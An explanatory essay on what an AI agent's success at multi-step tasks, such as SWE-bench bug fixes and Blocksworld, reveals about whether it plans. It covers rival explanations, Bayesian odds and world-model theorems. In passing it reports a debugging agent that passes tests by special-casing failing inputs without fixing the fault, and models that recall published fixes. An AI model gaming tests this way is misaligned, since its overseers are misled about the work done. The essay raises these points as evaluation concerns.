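# What Success on Multi-Step Tasks Shows About an AI Agent's Planning Algorithm

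## What planning is and what success could show about it

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by working out in advance what they would lead to. An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly on an environment, such as a game board, a website or a folder of code, to reach a goal. Agents built on language models now finish tasks that take dozens of steps, and people commonly describe them as planning. That description may well be true, but it is about how the agent chose its steps, and a finished task is evidence mainly about where those steps led.

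Software repair is a convenient example because researchers have recorded so much of it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, consists of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the bug report and the code, and it passes if its changed code satisfies a set of tests that it never sees. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran five combinations of model and surrounding software on all 500 bugs. The median run took between 14 and 33 steps, depending on the combination, so a thirty-step fix is ordinary. In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) describe each step as a thought that the model writes down, an action such as opening a file or running a test, and the result of that action.

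In thirty such triples, the agent might read and search files, write a script that reproduces the bug, edit a function, get a failed test, edit again, and get a pass. It could have reached the same test result by comparing several possible edits and working out which tests each would break, by following a routine (search, reproduce, edit, test) that works on most bugs, by remembering the published fix, or by changing things until the error went away.

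The record of an agent's steps gives more information than whether it passed, but the tidiness of those steps doesn't show whether the agent planned them. Shu and colleagues compare two agents that fixed the same bug in pytest, a Python testing tool. Claude Code needed 10 steps and had no failed actions, while OpenCode needed 49, with repeated failures and recoveries. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) graded 1,136 passing runs and classed 10.7% of them as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent retried blindly, broke things it had already fixed, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. An agent that remembers the patch will go straight to it without needing to plan, while an agent that looks ahead but understands the code poorly will still hit many failures. The *AgentLens* score also rewards runs that move in order from exploring to editing to testing, which an agent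 can do by following a fixed routine.

### States, actions, policies and models

Classical planning, the branch of AI that studies how to find action sequences that reach a goal, defines these ideas precisely. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) defines a planning task as a tuple ⟨S, A, γ, s₀, G⟩, where S is the set of possible states, A the set of actions, s₀ the starting state and G the set of goal states. The transition function γ(s, a) gives the state that results from taking action a in state s, and is undefined if a is impossible in s. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is valid if, starting from s₀, each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last state is in G. For the bug-fixer, a state is roughly the contents of all the files, an action is an edit or a command, and the goal states are those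 in which the tests pass.

A transition model, also called a world model, is an agent's prediction of γ. Because γ is a property of the world, the agent's model of it can be wrong, or the agent may have no model. A policy maps the agent's goal and what it has observed to its next action. Every agent has a policy, including an agent that plans, since planning is one way of computing the policy's output.

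When outcomes are uncertain, researchers usually replace γ with probabilities and the goal with rewards, which gives a Markov decision process. The value of an action is then the total reward the agent can expect after taking it.

A toy case makes the terms concrete. A robot in a hall has to get through a locked door, and the key lies in a cupboard. The robot has two actions. "Cupboard" takes it to the cupboard, where it picks up the key. "Door" takes it to the door, and through it if the robot holds the key. Everything that can happen in two steps fits in a small tree:

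```
in the hall, no key
├── cupboard → at the cupboard, with key
│       ├── cupboard → at the cupboard, with key
│       └── door → through the door (GOAL)
└── door → at the door, no key
        ├── cupboard → at the cupboard, with key
        └── door → at the door, no key
```

Tree search builds such a tree from a transition model, scores the ends of its branches, and takes the first action of the best branch. Here, one of the four branches reaches the goal. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) points out that K options at each of N decisions make K^N sequences. If the bug-fixer had only five options at each of its thirty steps, there would be about 9 × 10²⁰ sequences. Practical methods therefore follow the promising branches and estimate the rest. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, averages the results of many simulated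 runs.

Hierarchical planning also reduces the search by having the agent plan first over subgoals and then over the actions that reach each one. Suppose the robot's trip has two legs, first to the key and then to the door, and each leg takes ten small movements with four directions to choose from each time. Searching the whole trip at once means considering about a trillion sequences (4²⁰), while searching each leg separately means considering about two million (2 × 4¹⁰). This reduction depends on starting with the right subgoals.

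### Looking ahead and remembering

A robot can get through the door without searching a tree. It might have tried both actions many times and stored a value for each, so that "cupboard" now scores higher whenever it has no key. This is model-free control, in which the robot acts on values or habits learned from past rewards. In model-based control, the robot uses a transition model to compute the values when it chooses. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe the trade-off in people, who seem to use both. Stored values allow quick choices but require experience of the same or similar situations. Simulation is slower and takes more computation, but it can find a good action in a situation the person has never met.

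In an in-between case that often causes confusion, all the planning happens before the robot moves. Suppose a training program uses a transition model to search the tree, finds the answer, and writes two rules into the robot: without the key, go to the cupboard; with the key, go to the door. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, call this background planning. The robot then acts from a cached policy, a set of stored responses that produce good actions without lookahead. In decision-time planning, the agent forms possible sequences of future actions when it has to choose, and evaluates their predicted consequences before it acts.

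Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into three conditions. An agent plans at decision time if it

1. forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions;
2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences; and
3. is influenced by the plans when it acts.

Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit world model that the agent consults. Bush and colleagues dropped that requirement because they studied an agent built without one. Any way of predicting consequences satisfies their second condition.

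Each condition excludes something that might otherwise pass for planning. A robot that scores only its next move, and heads for the door because the door is nearer the goal, forms no plan. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) models the step-by-step reasoning of language models in this way, as a "step-wise greedy policy" that judges each action locally. A robot that recites "cupboard, then door" from habit and follows it has a plan but evaluates nothing. A robot could also draw the whole tree and mark the best branch, but then act on its old two-line rule. As long as the rule and the tree agree, this robot acts exactly as a planner would, and only tampering with the tree would reveal that the tree has no effect on its actions.

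An agent can meet these conditions and still plan badly. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning as simulating the possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value. Read strictly, their definition would exclude anyone who plans badly, so any poor choice would count as proof that no planning had occurred. The looser conditions therefore seem better for judging agents.

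### Where a language-model agent could plan

A language model is a function from a text to a probability distribution over texts that might follow, so it cannot open a file on its own. Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, describe how designers build agents by connecting one or more such models to tools and memory. The program that connects them is called the scaffold. The simplest scaffold sends the model the task and the history so far, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the history, and calls the model again. The model often writes some reasoning before it writes an action, and this text is called the reasoning trace.

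So planning has four places where it could happen.

It could happen in training, as background planning or something like it, with the agent merely reaping the benefit later.

Planning could happen in the network's activations, the numbers that the model computes between reading its input and producing the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that activations in two models carried information about upcoming tokens, though this information decreased steeply for tokens further ahead. Anticipating a few tokens is much simpler than comparing two ways to repair a program, so this finding doesn't show that a model can do the latter in its activations.

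An agent could plan in its written trace. For example, a model might write that changing one function would break its callers, so changing the caller is safer. It might also write a numbered list and then do something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". Where the gap is wide, the written plan fails the third condition.

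Planning could also happen in the scaffold around the model. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes a lookahead planner that works this way. At each step, one call to a language model proposes K promising actions, a world model predicts the next state for each, and a final call compares the predictions and picks an action, for a total of K + 2 calls. The Modular Agentic Planner, which Liu and colleagues discuss, uses separate language-model modules to split up the task, propose actions, predict states and evaluate them, and it adds a tree search. Reading the code of such a system can confirm that it looks ahead, but this shows very little about the model inside, which may only ever handle one narrow subtask at a time. The claim that "the agent plans" can therefore be true of the whole system but false of the model, so it should specify which one it refers to.

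### Four claims, in rising strength

People who say that a successful agent "can plan" may have any of four things in mind.

| Claim | What it asserts | For the bug-fixing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The agent can do this class of tasks | It fixes bugs of this kind, including new ones |
| World-model | Its policy contains accurate information about what its actions lead to | It has information about which tests an edit would break |
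| Lookahead | It evaluates future consequences at the time it chooses | It compares the predicted results of several edits before making one |
| Algorithm | It uses one particular procedure | It compares them by tree search, or by planning over subgoals first |

Each claim commits the speaker to more about the process than the one before it, but the later claims do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, a robot can look ahead perfectly well and still walk to the wrong room because its map shows the key there.

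A single success does not establish even the first claim. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a task's identifier and a fragment of one sentence from the bug report, produced the fix that the developers of Django, a web framework, had made. Every frontier model in OpenAI's test could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. An agent that passes this way has shown only that it knows that patch. The class of tasks also needs to be stated with some care. In the experiments of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, which used the same underlying tasks in two formats, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write out a complete plan, but only 40% when it had to act step by step and one impossible action ended the attempt.

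A network can be competent at a task even when its world model is inaccurate. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The networks' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. Yet when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' outputs, it looked little like Manhattan, with streets at physically impossible angles and flyovers passing over other roads. Producing legal turns is a modest competence, but anyone checking the directions one turn at a time would have concluded that the networks had learned an accurate map of the city.

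An agent can also have accurate information about the consequences of its actions without using it to choose. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models find their way through small grids, seeing only the neighbouring cells and keeping a record of the cells already seen. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's activations, to recover how far from the goal each possible move would leave the agent. In 34% to 58% of positions, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%. At the positions where only the probe was right, the third condition fails, at least for the information that the probe recovered. However, the models reached the goal in only 13% to 58% of the grids, so the result concerns individual choices rather than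 success on whole tasks. The probe was also trained on the right answers, so it shows what an observer can extract from the activations, and the network itself may never have combined that information to compare moves.

Finally, an agent can look ahead using a different algorithm from the one we would guess. Bush and colleagues examined an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and concluded from evidence inside its network that the agent meets all three conditions. Its search appears to extend several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The obvious guess would have been Monte Carlo tree search on a learned model, the method used by the well-known game-playing system MuZero.

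## Stating the claim and its simpler rivals

To judge a success, it is best to write down the exact claim about the agent before going through the results, because a phrase as loose as "it planned" will fit almost anything the agent did. A usable claim specifies the class of tasks, what does the planning (the model alone or the model with its scaffold), and which of the four types of claim it is: competence, world-model, lookahead or algorithm. For the bug-fixing agent, a lookahead claim might be: "When it repairs Python projects, the model predicts the results of at least two possible edits before it makes one."

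The next step is to list the rival explanations, the simpler procedures that would produce the same success. The list depends on the claim. If an agent solves every puzzle of some kind by following a fixed recipe, that is no objection to a competence claim, because the agent can solve those puzzles, but it is a serious objection to a lookahead claim. Claiming that the agent runs a tree search requires ruling out the recipe as well as every form of lookahead other than tree search. Most people who call an agent a planner seem to mean that it looks ahead, so the rivals below are rivals to the lookahead claim.

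### What else could produce the success

The agent may remember the solution, as GPT-5.2 did with the Django fix. An evaluator can test for this by renaming everything in the problem, or by using a problem that was unpublished when the model's training ended. An agent that depends on memory should then do much worse, while one that plans should do about as well as before.

A cached policy, such as the robot's two stored rules about the cupboard and the door, covers more situations than a remembered solution. Suppose somebody moves the key to a desk and tells the robot. A robot that looks ahead can go to the desk, while the robot with the cached policy still goes to the cupboard. But this test only works if the training never covered halls with the key in different places. If it did, the stored responses could depend on where the key is, and the robot would pass without looking ahead. It is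 hard to be sure that any change is new to a language model, because its training text is vast and mostly secret.

Testing an agent on new problems does not reveal whether it is following a domain rule, because such a rule works on new problems as well as old ones. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, imagine a customer-service agent that answers every complaint with an immediate refund and earns the same "satisfied" ratings as an agent that asks questions and resolves the complaint. They suggest varying the complaints. If the agent treats a trivial complaint and a complicated one the same way, it is probably following a script.

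The agent may also be reacting to feedback. The bug-fixer can change a line, run the tests, change the line listed in the error message, and repeat until the tests pass. It never has to predict what an edit will do. An evaluator can test for this with a task in which the agent could make a mistake it cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file it will need later. An agent that only reacts will discover the problem too late. The evaluator can also remove the feedback by asking for the complete sequence of actions before any of them runs.

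Succeeding through repeated attempts requires even less of the agent, since it doesn't have to learn anything from one try to the next. It might submit five patches, or its operator might run it five times and report only the run that passed. The chance of at least one pass rises with every try, so the evaluator needs to know how many attempts were made, including discarded ones, and how often the first attempt succeeds.

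Some of the success that people credit to the model may come from the scaffold. An appendix to *Planning with Transformers* (2026) traces a six-block puzzle in which a loop repeatedly calls a language model. Each prompt contains the current stacks, the goal and a label such as "unstacking", and the model writes one move along with the material for the next prompt. The model handles only one step per call, so a long correct solution is not evidence that it considered a long sequence of moves. An evaluator can test what the loop contributes by removing it, or by keeping it and substituting a weaker model. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) likewise argues that an evaluation must account for how the environment is set up and the terms on which the agent uses its tools.

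Finally, the agent may be lucky. Only one of the four two-step sequences in the robot's hall leads through the door, so a robot that tosses a coin at each step gets through one time in four. It would get through ten such halls in a row only about once in a million tries, so repeating the test on fresh problems exposes luck. Luck can explain success even on a long task, because a thirty-step repair may depend on only one or two decisions, such as which file to edit.

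These rivals can also combine. An agent could guess the right file, remember half the fix and get the other half from error messages.

### A tower of blocks

Blocksworld is a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks, one at a time, between stacks on a table. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, call it by far the most frequently used example in planning research since the 1960s. The usual version has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down on the table, unstack it from another block, and stack it on another block.

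In this example, A is on B, B is on C, and D is on the table. The goal is the same tower with D on top.

```
start            goal

                  D
A                 A
B                 B
C   D             C
```

An agent that compares possible sequences of actions should find that two actions are enough. Another agent might use the rule "put everything on the table, then rebuild", which takes ten actions.

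```
planner:   pick up D, stack D on A

rule:      unstack A, put down A, unstack B, put down B,
           pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, stack A on B,
           pick up D, stack D on A
```

If the test accepts any valid plan, both agents pass. Gupta and Nau (1992) explain in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that the rule solves every solvable problem with at most two moves per block. (They count lifting a block and placing it as one move, so the ten actions above are five moves.) A larger problem doesn't make it more likely that an agent searched. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiébaux report programs that handle ten thousand blocks in a second, using methods whose running time grows in proportion to the number of blocks.

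Language models can follow such a rule too. In an example from *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025), o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, received a written strategy for Blocksworld, took two towers apart and built the goal tower from the bottom up. On that problem, the blocks it removed had to come off anyway, so a planner could have produced the same moves. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) distinguish tracking the state of the blocks from running a script such as "unstack all". They could not rule out that their model was just repeating a pattern.

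In the four-block example, plan length separates the planner from the table rule. But Gupta and Nau also describe a more careful rule. If a block can go straight to its final position, with everything beneath it already in place, the rule moves it there. Otherwise, it moves a badly placed block to the table. This rule involves no lookahead, yet it puts D on A at once. A two-action plan is therefore evidence against the table rule but not against the more careful one.

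The careful rule can make more moves than necessary when it meets what Gupta and Nau call a deadlock, in which no badly placed block can go straight to its final position. Suppose P stands on Q and Q on R, while X stands on Y. The goal is P on Y on Q, and X on R. Only P and X are free to move, and each has to end up on a block that is still buried, so one of them must go to the table first. Moving P first allows a solution in five moves, while moving X first takes six. The careful rule chooses between them arbitrarily, while an agent that looks ahead can compare the two. Gupta and Nau prove that deadlocks make finding the shortest plan NP-hard, which means that no known method finds it quickly for every large problem.

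### How far a success should move the odds

An observation supports planning over a rival to the extent that planning made it more likely. In terms of odds:

odds of planning afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | planning) / P(observation | rival)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose that before seeing the agent solve the four-block problem, an evaluator thinks the odds that it plans rather than uses the table rule are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The figures here are illustrative.

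| Observation | Probability if the agent plans | Probability if it uses the table rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability of planning afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid plan of unknown length | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 21% |
| A valid plan of two actions | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 91% |

Both rows start from the original 20%. A two-action plan is already a success, so starting the second row from 21% would count the same evidence twice.

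The table rule solves every problem, but its probability of success is set at 0.85 because an agent following it can slip while carrying out ten actions. If the agent never slipped, success would count slightly against planning, and the probability of planning would fall from 20% to 18%. With the 0.85 figure, ten successes of the same kind would raise that probability only from 20% to 31%, even if each were independent evidence.

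The 91% also assumes that the table rule is the only rival. Suppose the evaluator splits the original 80% for non-planners into 60% for the table rule and 20% for Gupta and Nau's careful rule, and gives the careful rule the same 0.8 chance as the planner of producing the two-action plan. The probability that an agent plans, given that it produced the two-action plan, is then only 48%. Omitting a good rival can therefore distort the result more than getting the probabilities somewhat wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* cites a similar view from the philosopher Julian Reiss, that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how compelling those alternatives were.

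### Is the rule really simpler?

The starting odds of 1:4 need a justification too. People often justify low odds by saying that the rule is simpler than a planner, but "simpler" can mean that an explanation makes fewer assumptions, that the agent computes less when it acts, or that it has less to store. A rule can be simpler than a planner in one of these senses and more complex in another.

A lookup table of answers to every Blocksworld problem would need almost no computation when the agent acts, but a great deal of storage. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, giving 5,329 pairs of start and goal. Ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements and 3.5 quadrillion pairs. A planner stores only the effects of the four actions and a search procedure, but needs much more computation when it acts. The rule of moving every block to the table and then building the goal needs little storage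 and little computation, so in Blocksworld it is arguably simpler than either. Simplicity is harder to judge by counting assumptions. Explaining a success by memory requires assuming that the solution was in the training data and that the model retained it, which may be a bigger assumption than that the model did a little search.

Animal psychologists have argued over this for more than a century. The British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. The dog had first lifted the latch by accident and learned from the result, but someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought it understood latches. In 1894 Morgan set out the rule now known as Morgan's canon, which says that we should not attribute an action to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most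 people now read the canon as a preference for simple explanations. But Morgan warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, separates several versions of the precept. Under a strong version, researchers should conclude that the lower process is at work whenever the evidence fits both. Under a milder version, they should only hold off accepting the higher process until they have ruled out the lower. Fitzpatrick rejects both, arguing against the strong version that researchers can stay undecided when the evidence fits both processes, and that overlooking a real ability is an error, just as imagining one is. An explanation by simple learning may also need more assumptions about the animal's past experience. In the Blocksworld case, someone who followed the strong version would conclude from a valid plan that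 the agent used the table rule, even though the plan barely changed the odds either way.

The canon has a better defence than an appeal to simplicity. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, trace Morgan's own argument to two assumptions: that an animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the behaviour gives no reason to think that the higher one evolved. This argument probably does not carry over to language models. A model could search for Blocksworld plans without having learned the table rule, and it might have learned to search from training on mathematics or code.

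Researchers sometimes call the simpler explanation the "null hypothesis", as if it stood until someone refuted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a statistical null hypothesis gets this privilege from the design of the experiment, and that anyone who wants the same privilege for a rival explanation has to give reasons. For AI agents, there are often good reasons. If the published fix is in the training data, for example, that is a reason to favor memory at the outset, whether or not it is the simpler explanation. *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealisation* proposes using simplicity to come up with hypotheses but not to choose between them. That seems right here as well, where asking "what is the least this agent could be doing?" is a good way to find rival explanations.

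Besides, a large enough stock of rules is not simple. Handling deadlocks takes at least one more rule, and an agent that also books flights and repairs code needs further rules for each. A planner needs a new transition model for each kind of task, but it can reuse its search. With enough kinds of task, the planner has less to store. The model could still contain the rules, because language models have an enormous amount of storage and training isn't guaranteed to find the most compact procedure. But if a new rule can be added after every success, the stock of rules can fit any result and so predicts nothing. Whoever proposes such a stock should say in advance what the agent will do on the next problem.

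### Changing the circumstances

If agents with different procedures get the same score, evaluators need some other observation to tell them apart. Cherep and colleagues argue that evaluators should study AI agents as scientists study other things that behave, by observing what they do, changing their surroundings and interpreting how their actions change. They borrow the word "equifinality" for cases where different routes lead to the same result. In one of their examples, two debugging agents pass the same tests, but one writes special cases for the inputs that failed while the other repairs the underlying fault.

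Let M(π) be the score of a policy π, and φ(π) the property of interest, such as whether the agent looks ahead. If two policies have the same M but different φ, M does not identify φ. A behavioural test adds a measurement, B, which has to differ whenever φ differs. In the four-block example, M is whether the plan is valid, and B could be the plan's length. Length separates the planner from the table rule but not from the careful rule, so the evaluator needs a different problem or measurement.

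Changing the test conditions can reveal differences that scores don't show. Cherep and colleagues describe work by Raffin and colleagues (2023) on controllers for robot locomotion. On the usual benchmarks, a simple oscillator, which produces a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors, was competitive with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. With noise in the sensors, the trained controllers did much worse and the oscillator kept working. The noise revealed which controllers were using their sensors, but the simplest one coped best, so coping with a disturbance is not in itself a sign of planning. A useful test needs a change for which the claim and its rival predict different behaviour.

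That requires stating the rival precisely enough to predict individual choices. Pereira, Machens and colleagues did this in *Disambiguating planning from heuristics in rodent spatial navigation* (2019), which tested mice in a maze of raised walkways where a light marked one of 36 places as the goal. The rival to planning was "vector navigation", or heading in the direction of the goal. They chose a layout in which that direction often led away from the shortest route, and compared the mice's choices with both predictions. After nine days, the choices of all seven mice fitted planning better. This is good evidence against vector navigation but weaker evidence against remembered routes, because the layout stayed the same for all nine days. However, the goals were random, so a mouse would have had to remember a great many routes.

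Some critics think that no amount of such testing can settle how a system works. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, recalls the philosopher Ned Block's argument that a large enough table, with a suitable answer for every possible input, would behave exactly like an intelligent agent. A changed problem is another input, so the table would contain an answer for that too. Drawing on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the algorithm it follows, Konigsberg argues that behaviour alone cannot establish the algorithm. This is logically correct, but no real agent has room for Block's table, and every unforeseen change that an agent handles well makes a smaller table less believable. Compact rules are harder to rule out. Gupta and Nau's careful rule finds a shortest plan for every deadlock-free Blocksworld problem, so an evaluator could change the number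 of blocks, their names and their starting positions thousands of times without finding a failure.

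## What can be proved from success alone

Enough success of the right kind can prove that an agent's policy contains information about its environment, but behaviour cannot prove which algorithm the agent follows. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent does well enough on a broad family of goals, an observer can work out from its policy roughly how the environment responds to each action. The result holds for any architecture and training method. It supports the claim that the agent has a world model, but not the claim that it uses lookahead.

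Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers use "world model" loosely, for anything from a predictor of the next state to a learned simulator. Richens and colleagues use it narrowly, for an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, with a limit on the error. A network that only represents the current state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, has no world model in this narrow sense.

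### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem applies to an environment that has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent sees the whole state. The environment must also be "communicating", which means that the agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. Software repair can break this condition, since an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may be unable to return to the earlier state.

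The simplest goals require a certain state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. They can be joined in sequence or combined as alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot must clean the kitchen, clean the living room, and return to its charger, in that order or with the rooms swapped. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so this goal has a depth of three.

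The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The theorem assumes that the agent meets this standard on every goal up to depth n. The observer can then recover an estimate P̂ of each true transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

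For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, this is √(0.5/45), or about 0.105, so the estimate must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. Deeper goals can make up for a high failure rate. If an agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9), but does so on all goals up to depth 5,001, the estimate of the same probability is within 0.032 of the true value.

The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, the possible error at n = 51 and δ = 0.1 is 0.021, about twice P. An agent could meet the theorem's standard and still follow a policy that ignores a 1% chance that a command will wipe the disk.

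### How an agent's choices reveal probabilities

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose the cupboard in the robot's hall now sticks, so that a pull opens it only half the time, and that it closes again after each pull. An observer gives the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- turn left first, then open the cupboard on at most k of 25 pulls; or
- turn right first, then open it on more than k of 25 pulls.

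The robot cannot satisfy both alternatives, and its first turn shows which one it has chosen. The first turn adds one subgoal and each of the 25 pulls adds two (pulling the cupboard, then getting the required result), so the goal has a depth of 51. The robot cannot influence how often the cupboard opens, so it can only choose the more likely alternative.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | First turn of an agent with δ = 0.1 |
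|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 79% | Right |
| 11 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 12 | 50% | 50% | Either |
| 13 | 65% | 35% | Left |
| 14 | 79% | 21% | Left |

As the observer raises k, the robot has to switch from right to left at 12 or 13. Dividing by 25 gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. The error is much smaller than the guaranteed limit of 0.105, because the general bound also covers less convenient cases. If the cupboard opened 70% of the time, the switch would come at 17 or 18. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the observer can recover the whole transition model from the agent's choices alone.

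Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 random steps and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. However, the researchers had built the agents with explicit models, which the agents used to compute their choices. The experiment therefore shows that the recovery method works, but it is not evidence that an agent built without a model will acquire one. The argument for that claim rests on the theorem.

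### Immediate goals and long tasks

A companion theorem covers agents that are competent only at immediate goals, meaning goals about the next state. Such an agent needs only a stored list of which action is most likely to produce each result. Its preference for one lever over another doesn't show how often either works. The success rates could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%.

Richens and colleagues prove this by building a perfect agent out of such a list. They point out that any list also fits a world in which all actions have the same effect, and in that world the probability of a given result could be anything from 0 to 1. So the observer can't put any limit on the transition probabilities, even though the agent never chooses badly.

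This matters for long tasks because depth is the number of subgoals, not steps. "Eventually reach a state in which the tests pass" is a single subgoal, so a thirty-step bug fix may have a depth of only one. At n = 1 the bound's denominator is zero, so it guarantees nothing. The companion theorem covers only goals about the next state, so it doesn't apply here either. Neither theorem shows how much an agent reveals by succeeding at a long task with one final goal.

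### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent always makes the same choice in the same situation and sees the full state. Language-model agents usually violate both assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes them but requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets fails no more than half the time whatever the odds, and its choices reveal nothing about those odds.

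For m tries, with L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the new limit on the error is

√(2P(1 − P)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m

For the 25 pulls at P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.19, compared with 0.105 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof do not require the agent to move intelligently. It only has to judge correctly which bet is likelier to succeed. After the first choice, it can wander at random until it happens to reach the right place and take the right action, because there is no penalty for taking a long time.

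The result also depends on defining goals by the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If goals were defined by the agent's observations, an agent that observed the same thing in every state could be optimal without any information about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that the theorem might be false if agents were penalized for slowness.

The bets can also be much simpler. In the cupboard example, the two alternatives together cover every order in which 25 pulls might succeed or fail, about 34 million in all. Cifuentes shows that offering two sequences is enough, such as r successes in a row or s failures in a row. The agent switches between them roughly where P^r equals (1 − P)^s, so the observer can solve that equation to estimate P. The agent therefore needs to be competent at far fewer kinds of goal than the original theorem assumed.

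### A table that passes without planning

Suppose an agent looks up its actions in a table that lists the best action for every goal and every history, all worked out in advance. Its failure rate is zero, so the theorem applies to it, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from its choices. The world-model claim is therefore true of this agent. But the lookahead claim is false, because the agent forms no sequences of actions and predicts no consequences when it acts. Richens and colleagues say they proved that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model for planning.

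As with Block's table, no real agent has room for all the entries needed to cover the full family of goals. A forum post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, makes this point about machine-learning models. Cifuentes estimates that the number of goals grows roughly as 2 to the power 2^(n × states × actions), where n is the depth. With two states, two actions and a depth of two, that is already 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷.

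But the proof uses only a tiny part of this family. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 transition probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), and the original method needs about 25 bets for each. An agent could store the first move for each of these 50,000 bets in a small file, act at random after that, and still meet every condition the proof uses. It could even store just the 2,000 switching points, each roughly a transition probability multiplied by 25. Such a table is a rough copy of the transition model, as the theorem requires, but it contains no procedure for finding a plan.

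An evaluator could quickly expose this agent by giving it any other kind of goal. But ruling out larger tables depends on how much the agent can store, which is not part of the theorem, and a compact rule would need very little storage.

An agent can also look ahead with an inaccurate world model, like the robot whose map shows the key in the wrong room. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examined planning agents under conditions that made an accurate model hard to learn, such as limiting them to a much smaller model. Such an agent may fail the theorem's test of competence even though it looks ahead at every step.

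### What one score leaves out

A benchmark score is an average over tasks, while δ is a worst case over goals, so a pass rate of 80% does not mean that δ is 0.2. If the agent always fails on a fifth of the tasks, and those tasks are possible, δ is 1. If even the best possible agent could pass each task only 80% of the time, the same score means that δ is 0. For real software, nobody knows what the best possible agent would achieve.

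The range of goals is a bigger problem. A bug-fixing benchmark has one kind of goal, passing tests. To apply the theorem, an evaluator would also have to give the agent goals that nobody wants achieved, such as making a flaky test fail on more than 12 of 25 runs, and find that it chose well between those too.

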